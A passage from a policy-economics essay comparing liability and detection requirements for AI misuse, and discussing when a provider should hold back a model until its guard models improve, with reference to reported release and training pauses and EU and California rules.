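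Under liability, the regulator doesn't need to know the best budget, because a provider that pays for all the harm (s equals one) will work it out itself. But if victims can trace only one harm in 20 to the provider, the damages must be 20 times the harm to have the same effect. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

Courts could instead hold a provider liable only if it was careless, but they would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fault-based rule requires more information than strict liability, under which the authorities only need to know the harm. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers liability for failing to take reasonable care, but also wants regulation because liability alone won't ensure safety.

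For catastrophic misuse, a detection requirement looks better than either alternative because it applies before a disaster happens and doesn't reward waste. For fraud with identifiable victims, liability could do more. Neither does much about small harms that nobody traces, unless the detection tests include campaigns that cause them.

### Holding back the model

A provider can also delay a model until its guard models are good enough. Suppose a new model would bring $30 million of benefits a month but do $40 million of harm a month, even with the best monitoring available today. Improved guard models, ready in two months, would cut the harm to $5 million a month. Waiting for them would spare society a net loss of $20 million.

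The provider might still want to release the model immediately. If it keeps $15 million of the monthly benefits as profit and bears 10% of the harm, it gains $11 million for each month it doesn't wait. Competition weakens the case for waiting even from society's point of view, because if a rival already sells a model with the same abilities, much of the harm will happen anyway.

Anthropic nevertheless paused general releases in November 2026. Johnson quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

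The pause may have cost Anthropic less than its lost sales. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days and one day's price can move for many reasons. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, so it had reason to repair its reputation.

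According to Ortutay, Amodei wants the law to block the release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so each company would lose fewer customers by delaying a release.

Existing rules address model release more directly than compute. The EU code requires providers to decide, before a model goes on sale, whether its risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, providers must add safeguards and assess the model again. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. In both cases, the company largely sets its own standard for what is safe enough.

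Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether the guard models had improved enough to justify ending a pause. A company that loses revenue every week of the pause has a reason to judge that improvement leniently.
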